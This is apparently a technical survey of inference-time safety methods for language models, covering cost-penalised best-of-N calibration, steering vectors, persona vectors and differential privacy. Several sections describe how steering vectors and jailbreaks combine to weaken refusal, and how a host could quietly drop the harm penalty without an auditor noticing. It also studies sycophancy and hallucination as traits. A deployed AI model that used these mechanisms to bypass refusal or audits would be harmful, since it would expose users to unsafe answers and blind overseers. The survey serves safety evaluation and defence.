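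2.0 − 1.5λ = 1.4 − 0.2λ, so λ = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46

Above this value, the second answer scores higher. The host has to find the λ that meets a chosen harm budget τ without giving up more helpfulness than necessary.

Formally, LARA maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, subject to an average cost of at most τ. For a fixed λ, the solution is the same as for fine-tuning with a single reward, with r_λ in place of r:

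q_λ(y) = p(y)·exp(r_λ(y)/β) / Z_λ

The best achievable value, including a credit of λτ for the budget, is

g(λ) = β·(average of ln Z_λ over prompts) + λτ

For any λ of 0 or more, g(λ) is at least as high as the best result within the budget, because the added term λ·(τ − average cost) is never negative for a distribution that keeps to the budget. Minimising g over λ therefore gives the tightest such bound. If at least one distribution has an average cost strictly below τ, this bound equals the best result within the budget, so the search over all possible distributions reduces to a search for one number, λ.

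That search is easy because raising λ never raises the average cost under q_λ. The slope of g is τ minus that average cost, and the slope never decreases because its derivative is the variance of the cost divided by β. The host can therefore find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval.

In the example, suppose the base model gives each answer half the time, β = 1, and the budget is 0.5. Without a penalty, q_λ chooses the riskier answer 65% of the time, and its average cost is 1.04. The search starts from the interval 0 to 4 and first tries λ = 2, which gives a cost of 0.36, so the penalty is stricter than necessary. It then tries λ = 1, which gives 0.63 and is over budget, and λ = 1.5, which gives 0.47. It converges to λ of about 1.39, where the assistant gives the riskier answer 23% of the time and the average cost equals the budget of 0.5.

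The same calculation can be used at inference time or in training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, had already used it to fix λ before training, so they could fine-tune a model once and avoid the repeated adjustments to λ in Safe RLHF.

### Estimating λ from sampled answers

Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from 2,000 prompts, with 20 answers to each from the base model. They repeat the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of these prompts and use the 97.5th percentile of these estimates to be cautious. The resampling takes about two minutes.

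They also prove that the estimate approaches the correct λ as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a sample of this size. With scores between −1 and 1, λ at most 1, and β = 1, its error term for 20 answers per prompt is about 345, even though the average cost can be off by at most 2.

Chittepu and colleagues treat the calibrated λ as exact for methods that choose among whole answers, but it is calculated for q_λ. Soft best-of-N approaches that distribution with enough draws, while ordinary best-of-N generally does not. In the pharmacy example with a budget of 1.2, the search returns λ = 0 because q_λ then has an expected cost of only 1.04. Best-of-20 with λ = 0 would return the riskier answer almost every time, at a cost of 1.5, which exceeds the budget.

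In their measurements this gap did no damage. With best-of-20 on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the average cost stayed within every budget that the model could reach:

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | out of reach |

The penalty on harm, λ, rises steeply near the end. As λ grows, the rule comes close to returning the least harmful of the 20 answers regardless of helpfulness, but even always choosing that answer would not bring the average harm down to −5. Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it can teach the model to write safer answers than any it would normally produce in 20 attempts.

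### Guided decoding, one token at a time

Guided decoding applies the score while the model is still writing. Before the softmax step, each candidate token gets the value

log p(token | text so far) + w·r_λ(text so far, with the token added)

Here w is the weight of the score, while λ remains the price of harm.

To reproduce q_λ this way, the host would have to add, for each token, the log of the average of exp(r_λ/β) over every way the base model might finish the answer after that token. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length.

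Practical methods use substitutes for the exact boost, and these can disagree. Suppose that half of the assistant's completions after "Yes" have a net score of 4 and half have 0, while every completion after "Ask" scores 2.5. With β = 1, the exact boost is 3.3 for "Yes" and 2.5 for "Ask". The boost for "Yes" is larger because the choice of later tokens can still favour the completions that score 4.

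ARGS, the simplest of the methods, uses a reward model trained on finished answers to score unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give unfinished text any score. For example, it could score every incomplete answer 0 and still fit its training data perfectly, but it would then provide no guidance until the last token.

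Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial answers. It assumes, often wrongly, that people who preferred one answer to another would also prefer its opening words. They show that the resulting token probabilities combine two fine-tuned models, one for each text length, and so don't match those of any single fine-tuned model.

CD-Q predicts the average score of the completions. In the example, this is 2 for "Yes" and 2.5 for "Ask", which reverses the order given by the exact calculation. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes using the score of the best possible completion instead. This gives 4 for "Yes" and 2.5 for "Ask", which overstates the advantage of "Yes".

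A λ calibrated on whole answers therefore has no guaranteed effect on the average cost of guided decoding. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this and call λ a heuristic in that setting. An earlier method, SITAlign, recalculates λ at every token. According to *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), this requires approximating both the best λ and the value of each continuation, so it doesn't give an exact guarantee either.

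### Comparison with fine-tuned models

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned both models to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The fine-tuned baselines were the instruction-tuned models, Safe RLHF, and SafeDPO, which trains on safety-adjusted preference data without reinforcement learning.

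For Llama they used 1,024 test prompts and two kinds of judge. The first was a pair of 7-billion-parameter models from the Safe RLHF project, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The second was GPT-4o-mini, which rated both qualities from 1 to 10. The paper reports these results as plots, which show the following pattern:

| Method on Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF project's judges | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
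| Safe RLHF | Best overall balance | Best overall balance |
| Best-of-20 with calibrated λ | More helpful than SafeDPO, similar on harm | Similar to SafeDPO |
| Best-of-20 with λ = 0 | Very harmful | Almost the same as with calibrated λ |
| CD-Q | Least harmful token-level method, but less helpful than the starting model | Best token-level method |
| ARGS and PARGS | Less harmful but also less helpful than the starting model | Poor on helpfulness |

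The best serving-time method thus performed about as well as the weaker of the two safety-trained baselines and worse than the stronger one. It also needs far more computation per request, because the host has to generate 20 answers and score each with two models. The host does not have to fine-tune the language model, which took four A100 GPUs for Safe RLHF, but it still has to train the reward and cost models.

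The judges' disagreement matters more than the ranking. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same ratings with the calibrated penalty as with no penalty. Chittepu and colleagues note that its two ratings were closely correlated across methods (0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised judges), which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. They therefore recommend relying on the specialised judges.

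This explanation is plausible, but those judges were trained on data that people labeled in much the same way as BeaverTails, so they may make the same mistakes as the models that selected the answers. Human ratings would be better evidence that the penalty reduced real harm.

The weak results for guided decoding conflict with those of Rashid and colleagues, who found that PARGS performed about as well as fine-tuning. Chittepu and colleagues used the same weight, w = 2, for all three token-level methods, so part of the difference may come from tuning. But ARGS also became safer largely by producing shorter answers in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, where Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) added a fixed harm penalty to ARGS on Alpaca-7B. The share of answers within their safety limit rose from 28% to 76%, while the average reward fell from 6.7 to 3.2.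 Many of the answers were very short, and the published samples include barely coherent text.

### A low average can hide harmful answers

LARA constrains the average cost over all prompts and answers. If 90% of requests get answers with a cost of −5 and the other 10% get answers with a cost of +5, the average is −4, which meets the budget used for Llama. In the two-answer example, the host meets its budget of 0.5 exactly while one customer in four or five gets an answer with a cost of 1.5.

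*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, criticises average-cost limits for this reason. It proposes a training method that compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, so that rare, severe failures count even when the average cost is acceptable. LARA does not include this stricter condition.

Ji and colleagues tried to limit the cost of each answer at serving time. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a harm budget and keeps track of what is left as the model writes. It samples several continuations at a time and penalises those that use up the budget or that a small trained network expects to do so. They compared it with best-of-N using a fixed λ of 5:

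| Base model and method | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29% | 1.1 |
| with best-of-500 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52% | 145 |
| with InferenceGuard | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 5.83 | −2.89 | 76% | 1.2 |
| with best-of-200 | 6.61 | −3.62 | 86% | 58 |
| with InferenceGuard | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

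On both models, best-of-N had the lower average cost but more answers over budget, so choosing by average cost would have meant picking the wrong method. The table also shows the value of combining training-time and inference-time alignment, since Beaver-7B-v3 had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF.

The title's claim of "almost surely safe" answers needs qualifying because the theorem assumes an optimal way of writing answers that never exceeds the budget. The real system searches a limited number of continuations, and it exceeded the budget on 9% of Alpaca's answers. Both the theorem and the percentages rely on the cost model's scores to define harm.

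Some harmful answers still pass learned scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports that GPT-4 judged slightly over 90% of answers above a chosen harmlessness score to be harmless, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) found a similar plateau at about 90%. Both papers present this as a reason to stop at a threshold instead of maximising safety, but it also means that up to one in ten passing answers may be harmful.

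Choosing the highest-reward answer can make these mistakes more common. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a host that samples N answers, removes those a safety model rejects, and returns the highest-reward answer that remains. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passed the filter but is unsafe. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The user then gets one of them 18% of the time with N = 20 and 99% of the time with N = 500. This can happen even if the filter's average error is tiny.

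The theorem does not apply directly to LARA, which subtracts a penalty instead of filtering, but LARA has a similar weakness. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low cost, raising λ does not penalise that answer and may even make it more likely to be selected. Wachi and colleagues show that a selection rule can limit the increase by staying close to the distribution of answers that pass the filter. Such a rule cannot remove the unsafe answers that were already there.

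### Calibration prompts and control over λ

The calibrated λ is right only for prompts like those used to find it. Chittepu and colleagues took both their calibration and their test prompts from BeaverTails, so they did not test what happens when users ask different kinds of questions. They suggest using the cautious percentile to protect against such a mismatch, but that percentile comes from resampling the same 2,000 prompts. Resampling mainly measures how much λ depends on which prompts happened to be drawn, and it cannot show how the assistant would treat a kind of question missing from them. A pharmacy that calibrated on general health questions could stay within its budget in testing and exceed it on questions about overdoses.

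Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many answers per request (N) as in calibration, because a smaller N makes the same λ too strict. A new system prompt or base model changes the distribution of answers and requires a new calibration.

Chittepu and colleagues set the cost budget at −4 for Llama, because its average cost was already low, and at 0.8 for Qwen, because it needed a looser limit. They describe training their cost model on comparisons, which determine only differences between scores. Without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point, neither budget corresponds to a particular level of safety. Huang, Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring a set improvement over the base model, which stays the same if all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant.

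Safe RLHF fixes the balance between helpfulness and harm in the model's weights, so changing it requires more training and a new version of the model. With LARA, the balance is a number in the serving stack, alongside two models trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* presents this flexibility as an advantage because acceptable thresholds differ between users and situations. For example, a pharmacy could use a stricter setting for customers than for its own pharmacists.

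The host could also temporarily set λ to 0 to make the assistant seem more helpful. In the Llama experiment, that would raise the average cost from −4.13 to −3.50. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the change, and an auditor who rated the answers with GPT-4o-mini would probably miss it, since its ratings for best-of-20 barely changed when Chittepu and colleagues removed the penalty.

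## Steering vectors added to a model that was already safety-trained

Best-of-N and guided decoding work with the base model's answers or token probabilities. A steering vector acts earlier, on the activations that produce those probabilities. Safety training works through the same activations, so a host that steers a safety-tested model may also change how the model responds to dangerous requests. Several experiments published in 2026 found such changes even with vectors intended for purposes unrelated to safety.

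### Building and adding a vector

Suppose the pharmacy finds its assistant too wordy, and the host wants shorter answers without fine-tuning. A widely used recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts from pairs of texts. Both texts contain the same question, but one ends in an answer that shows the wanted behaviour and the other in an answer that shows the opposite. The host runs the model on each text, records the activations h at one layer, and averages the differences over n pairs:

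v = (1/n)·Σ [h(question, wanted answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

Anything the two texts share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. In the standard version, the texts are multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter, and the host records the activations at that letter.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If one pair gives a difference of (2.5, −1.5) and another gives (1.5, −0.5), then v is (2, −1). While the assistant writes, the host replaces h at the chosen layer with

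h + α·v

at every token position. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. The host usually finds the layer by trying many and keeping the one where steering works best.

### How a vector for one behaviour weakens refusal

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. They calculated this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones. Adding it makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

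In the two-number example, suppose the second number measures refusal, and the model refuses whenever that number is above 0. A request for a dangerous drug combination scores 0.8, so the model refuses. At full strength, the vector for shorter answers lowers this score by 1, to −0.2, and the model answers. In general, if w is the refusal direction, steering changes the score from w·h to w·h + α·(w·v), so the effect on refusal depends on the component of v along w.

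With the steering vector at half strength, the score is still 0.3 and the model refuses. But a jailbreak, a wording meant to get around safety training, might lower the score of the same request by another 0.5, to −0.2, and the model would then comply. It would still refuse if only the vector or only the jailbreak were used.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Without jailbreaks, steering typically changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

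In five of the six models, the overlap between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these changes between vectors. That figure comes from the jailbreak with the clearest pattern, and the smallest model showed no relationship. The name of a vector's behaviour predicted the changes less well. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse more. Vectors that strengthened refusal could also make models turn down harmless requests.

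In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a developer might want to use. One, built from 100 harmless instructions, made models more willing to comply. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised attack success on plainly worded harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%, roughly a 19-fold increase. Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N, but steering has no comparable built-in limit.

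A compliance vector is close to a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. The second vector only made models format their answers as JSON. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed token probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens usually determine whether a safety-trained model refuses, because answers that start with something like "Sorry" tend to continue as refusals and answers that start with something like "Sure" tend to comply. A vector that makes an answer start with a JSON bracket can therefore prevent a refusal, even if the vector is unrelated to the subject of the request.

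### Attack success before and after a correction

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Li and Kasneci tried to keep a vector's intended effect while removing its damage to safety. They steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction by people), power-seeking and self-awareness. They chose these behaviours partly because steering changes them reliably. The tests used harmful requests in their original wording and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives attack success in percent at α = 1, averaged over all behaviours and tests or for the worst combination:

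| Model | Measure | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Li and Kasneci's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| | Worst | 43.5 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mean | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| | Worst | 20.6 | 59.5 | 35.9 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| | Worst | 4.7 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 8.3 |

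Llama had the best results before steering, and a safety report on its weights would have looked reassuring. Yet with steering, its worst-case attack success rate rose from under 5% to more than half. With the corrigibility vector, attack success on requests without a jailbreak rose by 16 points at α = 1 and by 44 points at α = 1.5. Safety researchers want models to be corrigible, so a host could easily assume that such a vector is safe.

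The Llama results also show that refusal does not depend on a single linear direction. For one jailbreak, attack success averaged over the three behaviours rose by 30 points at α = 1.5 and by 24 points at α = −1.5. If refusal depended on a single direction, reversing the vector should have reversed its effect.

The obvious repair is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the known refusal direction r, where r has length 1:

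v* = v − (r·v)·r

In the two-number example, r = (0, 1) and v = (2, −1), so v* = (2, 0). The assistant's answers still get shorter, and its refusal score stays at 0.8. But on real models this repair recovered little, as the fifth column shows. Li and colleagues had already found that it typically reduced the changes in attack success by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal uses several directions and that later layers can recreate the component the host removed.

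### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci keep the same formula but learn r from data. Their method, constrained ablation, searches for the direction whose removal does most to restore refusal. The corrected vector must produce nearly the same outputs as the original on prompts about the steered behaviour, and it must not increase how often the model refuses harmless requests.

To measure refusal, they compare probabilities for a short list R of tokens such as "cannot" and "sorry". If p is the unsteered model's distribution over next tokens and q the steered model's, the loss is

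D = Σ p(s)·ln[p(s)/q(s)], summed over the tokens s in R

If "cannot" has a probability of 60% without steering and 20% with it, this token adds 0.6·ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.66 to the loss. If the corrected vector raises the probability to 80%, the token adds −0.17. The loss therefore keeps falling as refusal becomes stronger than the original model's, which explains how attack success on the Qwen models could fall below its level without steering.

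The search for r balances the three aims the way Safe RLHF balances helpfulness and harm, with a self-adjusting weight for each condition. The method then scales the corrected vector to the original vector's length. In the example, (2, 0) becomes (2.24, 0), so the push towards shorter answers is slightly stronger than before.

The corrected vectors had about 105% of the original vectors' behavioural effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. Li and Kasneci interpret the values above 100% as a sign that the harmful component had been counteracting the intended one, though the rescaling may account for part of the gain. False refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

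Both conditions matter. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for the corrigibility vector on Llama, refusals of such harmless requests rose by 50 points, and the steered behaviour became weaker than with no steering. Separating safety from the steered behaviour therefore requires care, and a host that optimised refusal alone would make the assistant much less useful.

A correction for one vector also does not fully work for another. The learned directions for the three behaviours overlapped but were not the same. When Li and Kasneci averaged them and removed the average from a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), steering still raised attack success by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 before the correction. A correction learned specifically for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Each such correction takes about 90 minutes on one A100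 processor for a model of this size.

Li and Kasneci also tested a vector for shorter answers, like the one the pharmacy wants. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector raised average attack success by 8 points, while the corrected version lowered attack success by 12 points and shortened answers about as much. This is evidence that the method also works for behaviours with no obvious link to safety.

Their summary is somewhat too optimistic about stronger steering. They state that corrected vectors stay within 5 points of the unsteered model for every model, strength and type of test, but these figures average over the three behaviours. With the corrected corrigibility vector on Llama at α = 1.5, attack success for one jailbreak was still 12.5 points higher than without steering, compared with 47 points higher for the original vector. A host that tested the corrected vector only at α = 1 would have missed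 this increase. The correction also doesn't remove other side effects of steering. The corrigibility vector lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by about 7 points with or without it.

### Persona vectors at serving time or during fine-tuning

Developers can also steer a model during training. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make things up). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a similar construction, in which the developer prompts a model first to show a trait and then to suppress it, averages the activations over each set of answers, and takes the difference between the two averages.

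A host can subtract this vector while the model serves users. Alternatively, the developer can use preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector takes away the pressure on the model to learn the unwanted trait.

Suppose a model has a hallucination level of 1 and the fine-tuning data would push it to 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights enough to raise the level by 4. If a steering vector added during fine-tuning raises it by 3, the we weight changes only need to raise it by 1. When the developer removes the vector, the level is 2 instead of 5. Preventative steering counts as training-time alignment because the finished model needs no intervention at serving time.

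Chen and colleagues found that preventative steering largely preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Chen and Arditi (2025) then compared the two uses directly in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also became more prone to making things up.

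Both methods brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector at serving time reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. With preventative steering, accuracy on the new facts was 79% and MMLU scores hardly changed. Chen and Arditi argue that stating a newly learned fact and inventing one are similar for the model, since both go beyond its original knowledge. If so, subtracting the vector would suppress both, which would explain the difference.

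These results made preventative steering look like the better choice, but they measured only capability and the trait itself. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, published an audit that added three safety tests. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, changed as follows:

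| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 | Hallucination, strength 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 | Sycophancy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

The vector meant to reduce hallucination improved refusal far more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the improvement in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where trait expression was still above 96% on every model. Even at strength 3, trait expression was at least 70%. Llama's attack success was lowest, at 14.5%, at a strength of 2.25 rather than at the strongest setting.

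The high starting values suggest that fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had damaged refusal, and that preventative steering undid some of that damage. If the hallucination vector also pushes towards compliance, it would supply some of the compliance that the weights would otherwise learn, and the arithmetic above would apply to refusal too. This would explain the direction of the change, but not why refusal moved so much more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues did not test the original models on HarmBench, so the audit does not show whether steering restored their refusal behaviour or made them more cautious than before.

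For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results, so a developer who ran only one of them could have reported either a gain or a loss in safety. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench score did not change, and the score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%. But compliance with unsafe prompts from a third test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, the HarmBench result got worse while the XSTest result improved slightly.

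The usual quality checks would not have detected any of this, because the coherence of the answers stayed flat or rose slightly as steering got stronger, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs.

The audit does not show which route is safer. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small changes, such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, may be chance. They also applied serving-time steering to the original models, which showed the traits at levels of 4% to 34%, but applied preventative steering to models whose fine-tuning data raised those levels to between 89% and 100%.

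For serving-time steering, the paper reports only trait expression and coherence. Steering reduced trait expression to below 6% on every model, and coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination on Llama, where it fell to 40% at strength 3. The paper reports no safety tests or MMLU results for this method. A fair comparison would start from the same fine-tuned model, adjust both methods until they reduced the trait equally, and run the same safety tests on each.

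### Tests to repeat when a host adds a vector

A refusal rate measured before steering does not hold for the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a vector as a patch to the model's behaviour and repeating safety tests whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. These tests should include harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, since a vector that has little effect on plain requests can make a jailbreak more effective. They should also include harmless requests, because a vector that strengthens refusal may make the model refuse those too.

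Steering can also change behaviours other than refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models on refusal, bias or hallucination and checked the effects on 18 datasets. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given could make it more biased, less reliable in moral judgement and more willing to answer harmful requests. Vectors against hallucination also shifted political views, to the left in one model and to the right in another. Average side effects on reasoning stayed below 2%, so a host that checked only reasoning would probably miss these changes.

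Siu and colleagues limited such side effects by rejecting settings that changed the model's outputs on harmless prompts by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Without this limit, side effects often more than doubled. The check takes little compute, but it cannot replace a safety test, because outputs can stay similar on harmless prompts and still change on dangerous ones.

Another option is to steer only when a request needs correction. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each request's activations with those of requests known to need correction, and reduces the steering sharply when they differ. In tests by Siu and colleagues, a simpler version reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. For bias, it steered too often because the prompts that needed correction were too similar to ordinary ones. A host that steers selectively therefore has to test how requests are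 selected as well as the vector.

Safety tests of a system prompt cannot replace tests of a steering vector with the same purpose. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models personalities through either prompts or steering. With prompts, the ranking of personas by danger was similar across models, but it did not predict which models and personas would become unsafe with steering.

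The tests also need to cover the tasks the product performs. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors built from style prompts lost much of their effect when models wrote summaries or emails, and that combining several vectors made answers less coherent. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) points out that developers tune steering almost entirely on single chat replies, although models increasingly work as agents that use tools. If the pharmacy's assistant can also place orders, the host should test it while it places orders.

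Only someone who has the vector and knows its layer and strength can run these tests. An outside auditor who downloads the base model's weights has none of this information, and the host of a commercial service can steer the model without disclosing it. Preventative steering avoids this problem because the developer removes the vector before release, so anyone who tests the released weights also tests the vector's effects on them.

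## Differential privacy in training and differential privacy at each answer

The guarantee of differential privacy is proved mathematically, unlike a refusal rate, which is measured. How long its protection lasts during serving depends on whether the developer added it in training or the host adds it to each answer.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. In the definition that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give, a procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

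P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits the factor by which a probability can change, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. δ should be far below 1 divided by the number of records, because in the worst case each record has a probability δ of being exposed.

Suppose the pharmacy publishes how many customers asked about ibuprofen while taking blood pressure tablets, and the true number is 40. The sensitivity of a calculation is the most that one record can change its result, which for a count is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise with an average size of sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the average size is 2. The published number has an 18% chance of exceeding 42 if the true count is 40, and a 30% chance if one more customer makes it 41. The second probability is exactly e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the first.

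An attacker who is initially 50% sure that a certain customer is in the data can become at most 62% sure from this number. The limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues report that simple statistics usually have an ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners accept values up to about 10. At that level the worst-case guarantee is weak, though real attacks often reveal much less than it allows.

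Nobody can calculate the sensitivity of training a large neural network, so developers limit how much each training example can affect an update. The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each example, the direction in which that example would move the weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, averages all the gradients, and adds noise in proportion to the limit.

### Paying once or paying for each answer

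Under differential privacy, any further calculation on a model's weights or outputs keeps the guarantee as long as it does not use the training data again, a property called post-processing. Once a developer has trained a model privately, a host can use it to answer any number of questions, or publish the weights, without changing ε. Changes to the system prompt, decoding rule or steering vector do not weaken the guarantee either, unless someone derived them from the protected data.

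Private prediction leaves the trained model unprotected and adds randomness to each answer. The privacy losses from separate releases add up, a property called composition. If the pharmacy published its count 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 0.5, anyone could average the numbers and typically get within 0.3 of the true count. The total ε would be 50. Keeping the total at 0.5 would require noise with an average size of 200 in each number, which would make a count of 40 useless. If a small δ is allowed, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but a host with a fixed privacy budget can still give only a limited number of them.

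The two approaches also protect against different attackers. Private training protects against someone who holds the weights, while private prediction protects only against someone who sees outputs, such as the pharmacy's customers. It does not protect against the host, whose servers hold the unprotected model, or against a thief who copies that model.

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, argue that private training is too pessimistic for commercial services, because most attackers can only send queries. Protecting against these weaker attackers should take less noise. The argument does not apply when a developer publishes the weights.

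### The first systematic comparison

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020), the first empirical study of this trade-off, compared three private training methods with two private prediction methods. The experiments used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), and varied ε, δ, the amount of training data and the number of answers.

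Subsample-and-aggregate was the better of the two prediction methods. It splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each. Each model then votes on the label, so one record can affect only one vote. The host picks a label with probability proportional to exp(β × votes for that label), where β is ε divided by the number of answers the host plans to give.

For example, suppose 200 of 256 models vote for "7", the rest spread their votes evenly over the other nine digits, and ε is 1. With a budget of 10 answers, the host returns "7" almost every time. With 100 answers it does so 44% of the time, and with 1,000 answers 12% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected from random guessing.

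The experiments showed the same decline. This table gives the number of answers beyond which private training was more accurate at ε = 1:

| Images and model | δ | Private training ahead from |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear model | 0 | About 80 answers |
| MNIST, linear model | 0.00001 | At least level at every budget |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 0.00001 | About 5 answers |

Private prediction did best with small budgets and little training data. The other prediction method, which adds noise directly to the model's scores, did badly throughout. Both approaches greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where even at ε = 5 the best private model fell at least 30% short of the unprotected model's 86.6% accuracy.

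Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that the accounting was part of the problem, since it counts every answer as if it revealed the maximum. The budget is an even bigger problem for language models, because each token is a separate prediction and one chat reply can contain hundreds of tokens.

### Private prediction for language models

With language models, unlike the image classifiers, a host can start from a public model that has never seen the private data, and use the private data only where that is safe.

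SubMix (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits a private text collection into parts, halves each part, and fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each half. If the two copies from one part predict similar next tokens, neither is likely to be relying on text that only it has seen, so SubMix gives them more weight. If they disagree, SubMix gives more weight to the public model. Each token uses up some of a privacy budget, depending on how much the prediction would change without one of the parts. When the budget runs out, the public model answers alone.

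Ginart and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia text, the public model scored 37.5 and a model fine-tuned without privacy protection scored 20.0. SubMix scored 26.9, achieving 61% of the improvement from unprotected fine-tuning. Its budget was 1,024 tokens, which covers only a few chat replies.

SubMix's guarantee, "operational privacy", relaxes differential privacy for groups of users so that the system can stop at a time that depends on the data. Its reported ε of 2 is on a different scale from ordinary ε. The paper's conversion formula turns it into an ordinary ε of about 13.5 at δ = 0.00001, so the guarantee is much weaker than the reported value suggests.

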